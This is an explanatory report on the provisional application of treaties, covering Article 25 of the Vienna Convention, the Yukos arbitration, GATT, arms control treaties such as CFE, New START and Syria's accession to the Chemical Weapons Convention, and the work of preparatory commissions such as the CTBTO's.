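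The conference also gave states the right to end provisional application, which the 1966 draft had not done. Belgium had complained that, under an earlier draft, a state could not stop applying a treaty unless the others agreed.

### The Commission's guidelines

The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) adds detail that Article 25 leaves out. Its twelve guidelines are not binding, although the Commission says they mostly reflect existing law. The UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021) brought the guidelines to governments' attention and stressed that provisional application is voluntary.

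States usually agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, but they can also do so through a separate treaty or a resolution of an international organisation. For example, the World Tourism Organization's assembly decided to provisionally apply an amendment giving its host state a permanent council seat, pending ratification. A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but under the Commission's rule the other states must expressly accept this. The Commission's own example, Syria's 2013 declaration about the Chemical Weapons Convention, barely fits this rule because the other parties only refrained from objecting.

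Provisional application can begin on signature, on a fixed date, when a state gives notice, or when an organisation decides. Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty on air traffic control on 29 April 2003 and applied it provisionally from 1 May. A state that has not yet ratified a treaty with many members can continue to apply it provisionally after the treaty enters into force for others.

Unless the states agree otherwise, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation to apply the provisions concerned in good faith. For everyday purposes, a state must therefore act as if those provisions were in force. But the International Law Commission avoided equating provisional application with entry into force, because some of the law of treaties does not apply to it, including most of the procedure for ending a treaty.

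A state that breaks a provisionally applied duty is responsible under international law, just as it would be if the treaty were in force. It can't defend itself by saying it never ratified the treaty.

Provisional application normally ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned. A state can also end it without deciding against joining the treaty. For example, it might stop applying the treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, or stop altogether while still planning to ratify. The Commission decided against a standard notice period, so a state may be able to stop immediately if the treaty doesn't set one. The state keeps any rights and obligations that arose before then.

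**Domestic law.** A state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform its obligations. Nor can it claim that its consent was invalid because, for example, a minister lacked the authority to give it, unless the violation of domestic law was obvious to other states and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. However, domestic law can limit a state's obligations if the agreement provides for it.

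### The Yukos case

Under Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty, each signatory agreed to apply the treaty provisionally to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A signatory could also opt out by declaration, but Russia did not.

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company. Between 2003 and 2006 the authorities drove it into bankruptcy with tax demands worth billions of dollars, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). Its former majority shareholders claimed that Russia had unlawfully taken their investment and brought the claim under Article 26 of the treaty, which lets investors take such disputes to arbitration. Russia replied that it had never ratified the treaty and that its own law did not allow arbitration of this kind of dispute.

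The case then depended on how to read the limit in Article 45. Suppose a state's law allows provisional application in general, but one of its statutes bars foreign inspectors from private factories. The state signs a treaty that requires such inspections and has a clause like Article 45. The table shows what would follow under three readings.

| Reading | Question to ask | Must the state admit inspectors? | Who adopted it in the Yukos case |
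|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Does domestic law allow provisional application at all? | Yes | The arbitrators |
| Provision by provision | Does this provision conflict with domestic law? | No | The District Court of The Hague |
| In between | Does domestic law forbid the provisional application of this type of provision? | Yes, unless a law says that such provisions must wait for ratification | The Hague Court of Appeal |

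The arbitrators chose the first reading in 2009. They held that the whole treaty, including Article 26, bound Russia because Russian law allowed the government to apply treaties provisionally. They worried that a state could otherwise use its own statutes to reduce its international obligations. Their final awards in 2014 totaled more than $50 billion.

The arbitration had its legal seat in The Hague, so Russia could challenge the awards in the Dutch courts. The District Court set them aside on 20 April 2016. It interpreted Article 45 as requiring each treaty provision to be checked separately against Russian law, and found that Russian law gave no basis for arbitrating a dispute about the state's use of public powers such as taxation. On that view, Russia had never agreed to arbitration.

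The Court of Appeal reinstated the awards on 18 February 2020. It found that Russian law did not bar provisional application of a clause like Article 26. It also found that applying Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law, so Russia would have lost even under the District Court's reading. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020) describes the court's approach as firmly favourable to investors, because the court reasoned that signatories accepted duties to create good conditions for investment as soon as they signed.

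In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's complaints about how the treaty had been read, but sent back an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dismissed that claim in February 2024, as The Jerusalem Post reported, and the Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest.

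In 2026 the shareholders were still trying to collect the money through the English courts, which have held that Russia is not immune from their jurisdiction (High Court, *Hulley v Russia*, 2026).

The words "to the extent" suggest that a state may apply only part of a treaty, which fits the District Court's reading better than the arbitrators'. But under that reading, other signatories would have to study all of a state's laws to find out what it had promised, and they might still get it wrong, as the Dutch judges' disagreement about Russian law shows.

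### What a drafter should take from it

A clause that refers to domestic law should specify whether it tests the treaty as a whole or each provision separately. Requiring each state to list the provisions it can't apply is safer still. A trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, reproduced in the United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States*, requires a party to notify the others of any provision it does not intend to apply provisionally. Every provision that no party has listed then applies provisionally.

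Drafters should also decide explicitly whether dispute settlement starts early. Without Article 26, Russia might have breached the same duties, but the shareholders would probably have had no tribunal that could turn the breach into a debt. (Arms treaties rarely let private companies sue, so a claim of this size is unlikely under one.)

The treaty should also say what happens when a state ends provisional application. Russia stopped provisionally applying the Energy Charter Treaty in October 2009, but Article 45 protects investments made before then for another twenty years, until October 2029. This is much stricter than the default rule, under which only rights that have already arisen survive. Such a long period of protection reassures investors, but it could also deter cautious governments from agreeing to provisional application.

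### A provisional agreement that lasted 47 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments concluded in 1947, set the main rules of world trade for decades without ever entering into force. Its negotiators expected a larger International Trade Organization to take it over. Eight governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, began applying it on 1 January 1948 under a separate Protocol of Provisional Application, and others followed. But the US Congress never approved the planned organisation, and the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950.

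GATT could enter into force only once governments accounting for 85% of the negotiating countries' foreign trade had accepted it, which never happened. It was applied provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, by which time 128 governments had joined GATT.

GATT's members had little reason to complete the formal steps, because provisional application worked and in some ways bound them less tightly. A government could leave on sixty days' notice instead of six months', and it had to apply many of the rules on trade barriers only where its existing legislation allowed. For about thirty years the United States relied on this exception to charge duties on subsidised imports without first showing, as the agreement otherwise required, that the imports harmed an American industry.

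The exception was still better drafted than Article 45 in that it covered only legislation that already existed, so a government could not widen it by passing new laws.

In 1956 Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor, proposed in an early draft of the Vienna Convention that the obligation to apply a treaty provisionally should lapse if final entry into force was unreasonably delayed or clearly became improbable. Under that rule, GATT's provisional application would arguably have ended in the 1950s. Article 25 contains no such limit. That was probably fortunate for GATT, because the alternative was no general trade agreement, but it means that a government can remain bound for decades by a treaty it accepted as a stopgap.

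### The democratic objection

Many constitutions require parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the state. If a government applies the treaty provisionally first, parliament votes on commitments that other states already rely on. In the Yukos case, Russia owes the money under a treaty that its parliament never approved.

At the Vienna conference, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said that their constitutions prevented them from supporting the article. The United States, South Korea and South Vietnam had proposed deleting it. The conference still adopted it by 87 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions. Waldock was surprised that states were worried, because no state has to agree to provisional application. This fairly answers the states' concern, but it doesn't help a parliament whose government is eager to agree.

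Governments have since described their positions to the United Nations, and they vary widely.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Australia | Generally does not apply treaties provisionally, with exceptions such as air services agreements |
| Austria | Does so only after parliament has approved the treaty |
| Belarus | Has done so more than 200 times |
| Belgium | Can be bound internationally, but the treaty has no effect in Belgian law without parliament's assent |
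| Brazil | Never does so, and made a reservation to Article 25 |
| Canada | Does so only after signing, and once any legislation it needs is in force |
| Colombia | Does so only for economic and trade treaties agreed within an international organisation |
| United States | Does so only in keeping with its domestic law |

Australia told the United Nations in 2012 that provisional application "does not sit comfortably" with its parliament's right to review a treaty before ratification. If a matter is urgent, Australia may instead exchange a legally non-binding political promise with its treaty partner. Brazil does not object if other states apply a treaty provisionally towards it, but it will not do the same for them. It still accepts the interim obligation under Article 18. In Colombia, a treaty on weapons would not qualify for provisional application. The president must send any treaty that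 is provisionally applied to Congress at once, and its application stops if Congress rejects it.

The American position is less definite. The Constitution does not mention provisional application, so a president who wants to apply a treaty before the Senate approves it needs another source of authority, such as an existing statute or the president's own powers. For GATT, the Truman administration relied on tariff-cutting powers that Congress had delegated. Congress was uneasy about this and stated in several trade laws of the 1950s that it was neither approving nor disapproving the agreement. A treaty that placed new duties on private companies would be much harder to apply this way, because a president usually needs legislation to impose them.

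### How drafters meet the objection

States can limit provisional application to the parts of a treaty that governments can carry out under existing law. The International Law Commission notes that this also lets a monitoring body start work early.

States can also set a time limit on provisional application. The European Union and the United Kingdom applied their trade agreement provisionally from January 2021 until the end of April, after one extension. Under the 2007 coffee agreement, provisional operation would lapse after about a year unless the governments that had accepted it decided to continue. Members can extend such limits if they want to. States extended a 1994 agreement on tropical timber several times, although it had never fully entered into force.

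Domestic-law clauses protect parliaments best when they require each state to finish its domestic procedures before it applies a treaty provisionally. Canada, for example, passed legislation before it began provisionally applying its trade agreement with the European Union in 2017. This requirement largely removes the democratic objection, because parliament has its say before the state is bound. Provisional application is still useful under such a clause, because a state that has finished its own procedures may otherwise have to wait years for others, as the early ratifiers of the CTBT have.

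Opt-in declarations let each state choose whether to apply a treaty provisionally. The Council of Europe used them in 2009 for Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which was meant to speed up the convention's overloaded court. Every member had to ratify the protocol, and only Russia had not. A separate agreement let any member accept certain parts of the protocol provisionally, and ten states did so, including Germany and the United Kingdom. The International Law Commission includes this agreement among its model clauses.

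They could go ahead because the court could use the new procedures in cases against them and the old ones in cases against other states. A limit on weapons is harder to apply to only some states, since a state may not want to observe it while its rival does not. Russia ratified the protocol in February 2010, and it entered into force for all members that June.

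## How have arms treaties used provisional application?

Governments have been more willing to start an arms treaty's meetings and notifications before it enters into force than its cuts or inspections. The table shows what they applied early.

| Treaty | Applied early | For how long | Left until later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, first stage | The commission and conferences, among other provisions | From November 1990 | Inspections and cuts |
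| The same treaty, second stage | Everything | 115 days in 1992 | Nothing |
| Open Skies | The commission, notifications and the naming of personnel | Nearly ten years | Observation flights |
| New START | The commission, some notifications, site diagrams and a ban on interfering with satellites | Ten months | Limits, inspections and regular data exchange |
| Mine Ban Convention | The ban itself, for states that chose this | Until entry into force | Destroying stocks and clearing mines |
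| Convention on Cluster Munitions | The ban itself, for states that chose this | Until entry into force for that state | Destroying stocks and clearing munitions |
| Arms Trade Treaty | The main rules on exports, for states that chose this | Until entry into force for that state | Records and reports |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, for Syria | Everything | 30 days in 2013 | Nothing |

### The whole treaty on conventional forces

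The states that signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990 at first applied only a few of its provisions. The treaty's commission, the Joint Consultative Group, had to meet within 60 days of signature. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*, the group's tasks in this period were limited to settling its procedures, deciding how to share costs, and discussing the provisions that already applied. The states could also call extraordinary conferences.

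These arrangements became more useful than planned when the Soviet Union broke up the following year. Its successor states disagreed about how to divide its weapons, which stalled ratification until they settled the dispute in May 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO, Ex-Foes Sign Long-Delayed Arms Treaty*. Eight of them joined the treaty in June, bringing the number of states that had to ratify to 29.

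The governments hoped to finish by a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July, but Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan would not be ready. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the talks in Vienna, proposed that everyone apply the whole treaty provisionally. He recalled that Washington's treaty lawyers "rejected it totally", according to a history of the inspections kept by the Federation of American Scientists. He could not raise the idea with the allies until the president and key senators had approved it.

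In most countries, provisional application did not pre-empt a parliament's decision. By 10 July, 24 of the 29 states had deposited their instruments of ratification, including the United States, whose Senate had already approved the treaty. Russia had ratified but did not deposit until September, and Portugal deposited in August. The three states that had not ratified accounted for less than a tenth of the weapons and territory that the treaty covered.

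On 10 July 1992 all 29 states agreed to apply every provision of the treaty from 17 July. The text of their agreement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), contains two useful safeguards. Provisional application would end after 120 days, so the last three states could not delay ratification indefinitely without putting the arrangement at risk. The treaty's deadlines would also run from 17 July, even after formal entry into force. The parties therefore had to bring their forces within the limits by November 1995, 40 months after provisional application began, rather than by March 1996, 40 months after formal entry into force.

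(Many people took this for entry into force itself. A British newspaper report of 15 July, Bellamy (1992), in *Europe arms treaty comes into force*, had the treaty coming into force the next night.)

Inspections began at once. The treaty opened with a 120-day period for checking each state's declarations, and NATO planned 251 inspections in the former Soviet bloc in that period, 45 of them American, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Canadian inspectors were due in Russia on 17 July, and an American team arrived in Moscow the next day. Armenia deposited its instrument on 12 October, and Belarus and Kazakhstan on 30 October, so the treaty entered into force on 9 November, after 115 of the 120 days had passed.

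The duty to cut weapons also applied from July, but it had little immediate effect. Under Article VIII, each state had until November 1993, sixteen months later, to complete the first quarter of its cuts. A state could start destroying tanks earlier, and inspectors could then watch, but no state had to destroy anything while the treaty applied only provisionally.

The parties used provisional application again in 1996, for parts of an agreement that revised the limits on forces at the northern and southern edges of the treaty's area. The International Law Commission lists this agreement as an example of partial provisional application.

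### Commissions, notifications and site diagrams

The Open Skies Treaty took nearly ten years to enter into force. Throughout that time, its signatories provisionally applied the provisions on its commission, notifications and personnel. Article XVIII allowed this for twelve months from March 1992 and let the signatories extend the period if all of them agreed, which they repeatedly did. The commission used the time to settle technical questions, such as how to test cameras and who would pay for flights.

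The treaty's central duty, to accept observation flights, did not apply until the treaty entered into force. Before then, signatories flew many practice missions over one another's territory, but they arranged these separately and any government could decline, so no state had a right to observe a place its host wanted to keep hidden. The practice flights probably made the eventual start smoother.

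New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, followed a similar approach but described it in more detail. The two presidents signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). The earlier START treaty had expired in December 2009, ending the two countries' inspections of each other's nuclear bases.

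Part Eight of New START's protocol lists what applied from the day of signature. An article-by-article analysis by the U.S. Department of State explains the main items:

- the treaty's definitions and its list of existing missiles, launchers and bombers
- a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where either side could raise questions about compliance or about a new kind of weapon
- nine notifications, which covered missile launches, bomber movements in major exercises and the commission's business
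- diagrams of every site that would later be open to inspection, due within 45 days
- the use of satellites and similar means to check compliance, and a ban on interfering with them
- a duty to reassure the other side about actions that might look ambiguous
- rules on which information either side could publish

The limits on warheads and launchers did not apply, and neither did inspections or the regular exchange of data. Neither country had to eliminate any weapons. If one chose to, it had to follow the treaty's procedures, but it did not have to notify the other side or leave the remains where satellites could see them.

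Some of this added little, because agreements from 1988 and 1989 already required the two countries to announce missile launches and major exercises. The ban on interfering with satellites was probably worth more, because a similar ban in START had lapsed in 2009. The site diagrams were preparation for inspections that could not begin until two months after entry into force.

As a result, neither side inspected the other's nuclear bases for about sixteen months. Supporters of New START in Washington used this gap to argue for quick ratification. If inspections had resumed when the treaty was signed, supporters would have lost that argument, and senators might have complained that the president was carrying out the treaty without their consent.

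### Bans that a state can choose to apply early

Three treaties on conventional weapons let each state decide whether to apply the central rules early. Article 18 of the Mine Ban Convention, reproduced in the United Nations' account of treaty practice, lets a state declare, when it ratifies or accedes, that it will provisionally apply the first paragraph of Article 1. That paragraph bans using, making, keeping and transferring anti-personnel mines. Article 18 does not cover the second paragraph, on destroying the mines.

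This division is slightly awkward because, if the paragraph is read alone, a state with mines in its depots would immediately break the ban on keeping them. Elsewhere, the convention gives parties four years to destroy their stocks, but Article 18 doesn't mention that period. A drafter copying the clause would do better to say whether the destruction period applies too.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has almost the same clause. Article 23 of the Arms Trade Treaty allows provisional application of Articles 6 and 7. Article 6 forbids some arms transfers outright, such as those that break a United Nations embargo, and Article 7 requires governments to assess the risk of other exports before allowing them.

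The Arms Trade Treaty lets a state make its declaration when it signs, while the other two treaties make it wait until it ratifies or accedes. A state that has ratified is already close to being bound. The first states to ratify the Mine Ban Convention, for example, could bring the ban forward by at most fifteen months, because the convention entered into force in March 1999. A signatory of the Arms Trade Treaty could apply the export rules for years before its parliament voted, even after the treaty had entered into force for other states.

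Only a minority of states made such declarations, and the declarations probably changed little. A government that volunteers to give up mines as soon as it ratifies has usually decided to give them up anyway, and it already has the interim obligation under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. But the declaration turns a policy into a legal duty, and it may give officials a reason to start work, especially on arms exports, where they need forms, criteria and trained staff.

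These declarations were also easy to make because they required nothing of other states. A government that thinks landmines are indefensible can stop using them whatever its neighbours do. But an optional clause would be of little use to two states with missiles pointed at each other unless both took it up together.

### Syria in September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta district outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. On 12 September Syria told the UN Secretary-General that it intended to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and two days later it deposited its instrument of accession. The convention would not bind Syria until 14 October.

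On 12 September, before Syria formally deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, its ambassador announced that the country was already a full member. A UN official thought Syria still had a few steps to take, according to The Forward's *Doubts Persist As Syria Becomes Full Member of Anti-Chemical Weapons Treaty*. The convention has no clause on provisional application, and the International Law Commission notes that the treaty's negotiators never discussed the possibility.

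Governments dealt with this gap in several ways. The depositary circulated Syria's declaration, and no party objected. On 27 September the Executive Council of the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, adopted a timetable for destroying the weapons. Its decision, OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), recorded that no party had objected and declared that provisional application gave "immediate effect" to the convention's provisions. The organisation's director-general said the council had endorsed Syria's request.

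That is still weak evidence of consent by all the parties. The council has 41 members, and the convention had 189 parties before Syria joined. Silence from the rest is not the express acceptance that the International Law Commission's guidelines require. The glossary of an older United Nations handbook, however, describes provisional application of a treaty in force as something a state can undertake unilaterally.

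On 27 September, the same day as the OPCW decision, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to comply with every part of that decision (text in Al-Bab's *Syria* (2013)). Members of the United Nations must carry out such orders under Article 25 of the UN Charter, so Syria was bound from that day, and it mattered little whether its own declaration had worked. Provisional application probably mattered more to the OPCW, which needed a basis in its own treaty for sending inspectors to a country that was not yet a party.

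The OPCW's council stated that its decision set no precedent, and it attached a similar statement to its invitation to Syria to attend the meeting.

Syria had to give inspectors immediate access to "any and all sites", including places that other governments named, and the Security Council added a right to speak to individuals. Inspections began on 1 October. On 6 October Syrian workers started cutting up missile warheads, bombs and equipment for mixing chemicals while the inspectors watched, according to UN News' *Destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme begun, joint UN team confirms* (2013). On 11 October, shortly before the convention bound Syria fully, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission had counted three sites where inspectors had worked. Its *Mission Update* (2013) reported that the total had reached 11 by 16 October.

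Syria also had to submit its formal declaration by 27 October, though the convention's ordinary rule would have allowed it until 13 November. It submitted the declaration on 24 October. By 27 October, inspectors had checked 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared (OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013)). The other two were too dangerous to reach.

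The early start therefore brought inspections forward by about two weeks and the declaration by seventeen days. These gains were small compared with the nine months planned for eliminating the weapons. But the agreement had only just replaced a threat of air strikes, and a month without visible progress could have revived that threat.

Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. It shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in June 2014, but by then the OPCW had begun to find gaps in its declaration, which Syria amended many times. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW inquiry held the Syrian government responsible. The convention's parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, the OPCW suspected more than a hundred sites of having links to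 the programme.

Syria kept hiding weapons for years after the convention bound it in full, so provisional application can't fairly be blamed for the concealment. But the haste meant that inspectors spent their first weeks confirming a list that Syria had written. They checked 21 of the 23 sites on it, which did not show how much Syria had left off. Early access got rid of a large declared arsenal sooner, but governments that took that access as proof of Syria's honesty were mistaken.

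### Inspection and destruction between rivals

Rivals have applied intrusive inspections provisionally at least once, in Europe in 1992. NATO teams inspected Russian bases without needing an invitation, under a treaty that was not yet in force. But the Soviet bloc had dissolved by then, and nearly every state had ratified. The White House expected the treaty to enter into force that autumn, so the states were starting early on a treaty they were already fairly sure of getting.

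When the United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010, they could not be sure it would be ratified. It needed the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, which did not vote until December. They left inspections and cuts until after ratification. Syria did begin destroying its chemical weapons early, but the duty fell only on Syria, and it was backed by a Security Council order and a recent threat of force.

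The difference probably depends on which steps a state can reverse. If a treaty fails, a government can stop attending a commission or sending notifications and lose almost nothing. It can't recover a missile it has destroyed or undo what the other side's inspectors learned at a submarine base. The less likely ratification is, the less sense it makes to take irreversible steps before it.

States may also leave inspections out for practical reasons, even when they trust each other. Inspectors need legal immunity, agreed equipment and trained escorts, and a legislature may have to provide for some of these. In 1992 the American inspection agency's first team could reach Moscow on the second day partly because the agency had been preparing since the treaty was signed twenty months earlier. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

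## What can a preparatory commission do before a treaty is in force?

A preparatory commission, the temporary body that sets up a treaty's organisation, can last for decades. The CTBT's commission has existed for thirty years and runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, but it has no right to inspect the site of a suspected test.

| Commission | Created by | Members | Main work | Years |
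|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed | The conference that negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention | Signatories | Registering mining claims, drafting rules | 1983 to 1994 |
| Chemical weapons | The signatories | Signatories | Writing inspection procedures, training inspectors | 1993 to 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban | The signatories | Signatories | Building and running a monitoring network | Since 1996 |
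| High seas biodiversity | The UN General Assembly | Open to all UN members | Drafting rules for the first conference of the parties | 2024 to 2026 |

### A separate decision by the signatories

The CTBT's signatories created its preparatory commission at a meeting in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The treaty mentions a preparatory commission in several places but does not create one. The signatories used a separate resolution, which did not have to wait for ratifications. The annex to CTBT States Signatories' *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) serves as the commission's constitution. The commission opened its first session on 20 November, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *First CTBTO Preparatory Commission meeting* (1996).

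Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member of the commission, whether or not it ratifies. China, Russia and the United States can therefore vote on the same terms as France, which has ratified. Members try to decide by consensus. If they fail, the chairman delays the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance.

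The members share the costs according to the UN's scale of contributions. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of being billed loses its vote until it pays, unless the other members accept that the delay was beyond its control. The treaty's own rule is less strict: a party would lose its vote only once it owed two full years' dues. Under the treaty, parties' payments to the commission will count towards what they later owe the permanent organisation.

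In October 2020, shortly before an election for the commission's head, 25 countries that had lost their votes because of arrears asked for them back. Many were short of money because of the pandemic. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reported that the members restored the votes of nine countries by a two-thirds majority, the first time in 24 years that they had taken a decision without consensus. A Russian proposal to restore the votes of 15 countries, including Iran, failed, as did a proposal to restore all 25.

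The founding resolution gives the commission the standing of an international organisation, which lets it sign agreements and employ staff in its own name. An agreement with Austria allowed its secretariat to open in Vienna in March 1997. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that it is not part of the United Nations, though the two have had a cooperation agreement since June 2000. (The commission usually goes by the initials CTBTO, which strictly belong to the permanent organisation.)

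Carlson argues that the members' long record of funding and hosting the network shows that they meant to bind themselves to prepare for entry into force. The argument is persuasive about states that have signed an agreement to host a station. But the resolution's only penalty for a state that stops paying is the loss of its vote.

If the treaty enters into force, the depositary must call the first conference of the parties within thirty days. The commission will give the conference draft rules, operating manuals, a budget and a report on whether the monitoring system is ready. The permanent organisation will take over the commission's property, debts and functions, and the commission will dissolve when the conference ends.

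### From a station to a government

The plan is for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By November 2025 the commission had certified 307 of these 337 facilities as meeting its technical standards (Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*).

| Technology | Stations planned | What it detects | How data reach Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground | Continuously from 50 stations, on request from the other 120 |
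| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean | Continuously |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Continuously |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at half the stations radioactive gases | As regular measurements of air samples |

The stations send their data over a secure network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there compare signals from different stations to estimate when and where an event occurred, and analysts then check the results. Laboratories can re-examine air samples that look unusual. Every member can receive the raw data and the centre's reports, and many have set up national centres to study them. In 2019 Carlson noted that the Vienna centre would need extra money to operate around the clock.

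Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but confirming that it was nuclear usually requires radioactive gas to leak out and drift to a station. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. About two weeks after the first, in 2006, a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up radioactive xenon. No station found any after the 2009 test, and after the 2013 test the gas took 55 days to reach Takasaki in Japan. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, so these detections did not depend on its cooperation.

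### What the commission cannot do

The American claim that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 shows the limits of the commission's powers. Robert Floyd, the commission's head, replied in February 2026 that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. On 17 February, American officials gave a precise time for the alleged test. Floyd then said that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone.

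NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that studies seismic signals, found a clear signal at only one group of instruments, in Kazakhstan, about 740 kilometres from the Chinese test site. In a statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, NORSAR estimated that an ordinary underground explosion of this size would have yielded 3 to 15 tonnes. If China had muffled an explosion in a large cavity, the yield could have been several hundred tonnes or more. The signal could also have come from a small earthquake. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

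**Inspections.** If the treaty were in force and China had joined, another party could ask China for an explanation and request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve. The commission has no such council and no right to enter any country's territory, so it can only prepare for inspections by training inspectors and holding exercises in countries that volunteer. It held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and planned another in Namibia for late 2026. An inspection might not have settled the Chinese case, because the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event, when much of the evidence would have faded.

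**Compliance.** The commission's scientists can describe a signal, but nobody has the authority to rule that a state has broken the treaty. After entry into force, the member governments, rather than the scientists, would make that judgement, and they could suspend a violator's rights or take the case to the United Nations. For now, governments can question one another at the commission's meetings but can't compel an answer. In November 2025 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy, complained that the United States had again failed to explain its plans for testing and had instead accused Russia of testing (TASS's *US fails to clarify its position on nuclear tests*).

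Once in force, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will oblige its parties to set up the monitoring facilities assigned to them, but until then the commission has to persuade each host. India withdrew the stations planned for its territory, and China had no certified station until December 2016. Other states have been more willing. CTBTO reported in April 2026 that the United States had nearly completed its share of the facilities with a station in Antarctica. Some members have asked whether stations should routinely share data before entry into force. Carlson reasonably answers that the commission can't be sure the system will work on the first day unless it practises with real data.

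### Who pays for thirty years of preparation

In 2020, the commission had about 260 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million. It spends about 80% of its money on verification, and much of that now goes to keeping stations working, which CTBTO (2026) called a central focus of its work in 2025. In August 2026, the European Union said it was worried about the commission's "zero nominal growth" budget, which does not rise with prices, and urged states to pay what they owed (The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

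CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that 95 of the 188 members had paid their 2026 dues in full by 23 August. China had paid part of its share, and neither Russia nor the United States was listed as having paid in full. They still had time to pay before losing their votes. An earlier edition lists 104 states that had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year. Russia was among them, two years after withdrawing its ratification, but the United States was not.

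The United States has fallen behind on its dues before. In May 2007 it lost its vote because it owed $38 million, when its share was nearly a quarter of the budget (The Washington Times, 2007). A permanent organisation would not necessarily fare better. The OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget in November 2026, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

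### Chemical weapons: ready to inspect, with gaps

The commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention lasted a much shorter time. It began work in The Hague in February 1993 and wrote inspection procedures, declaration forms and rules for protecting companies' secrets. It delayed most inspector training until the 180-day countdown began in October 1996, and more than a hundred inspectors were ready when the convention took effect the following April. Inspections began about five weeks later, in early June.

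In four years of preparation, the commission trained staff and developed working procedures, but it could not make governments compromise on questions they preferred to postpone. It left a long list of disagreements for the permanent organisation. Its members had not settled who should pay for checking the destruction of weapons, or when munitions from before 1946 still counted as usable. They also disagreed about how dilute a mixture of dangerous chemicals had to be before a factory no longer needed to declare it. The parties settled that question for some chemicals in 2000 and for others only in 2009.

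Some governments were less ready than the inspectors. The United States did not pass the law it needed for inspections of its private chemical plants until October 1998, and inspectors could not visit those plants until 2000.

### Mining claims and high seas rules

Before the Convention on the Law of the Sea was in force, the seabed commission granted exclusive rights to explore parts of the seabed, but not to mine them. A company or government agency that had already invested in seabed mining could register a claim if a signatory state sponsored it. The applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines. The commission gave the applicant half and reserved the other half for the future seabed authority.

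India registered first, in August 1987. France, Japan and the Soviet Union followed that December, after settling overlapping claims among themselves, and three more investors had registered by August 1994. The United States could not sponsor an investor because it had not signed the treaty. The commission's costs came out of the UN budget, and the United States withheld its share of them.

The high seas commission has had a simpler job because it has no monitoring network to build. The General Assembly set it up in April 2024 and let states take part even if they had not signed the agreement. The commission drafted rules of procedure and funding arrangements for the first conference of the parties. The agreement entered into force in January 2026, and the commission held its third session that spring.

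### Does a commission keep a treaty alive?

The CTBT's commission has given governments practical reasons to stay involved. They receive data that also help with tsunami warnings, their scientists work together, and they meet regularly in Vienna. Russia kept its membership when it withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the United States has kept building stations although it has never ratified. Without a commission, both might have disengaged from the treaty entirely.

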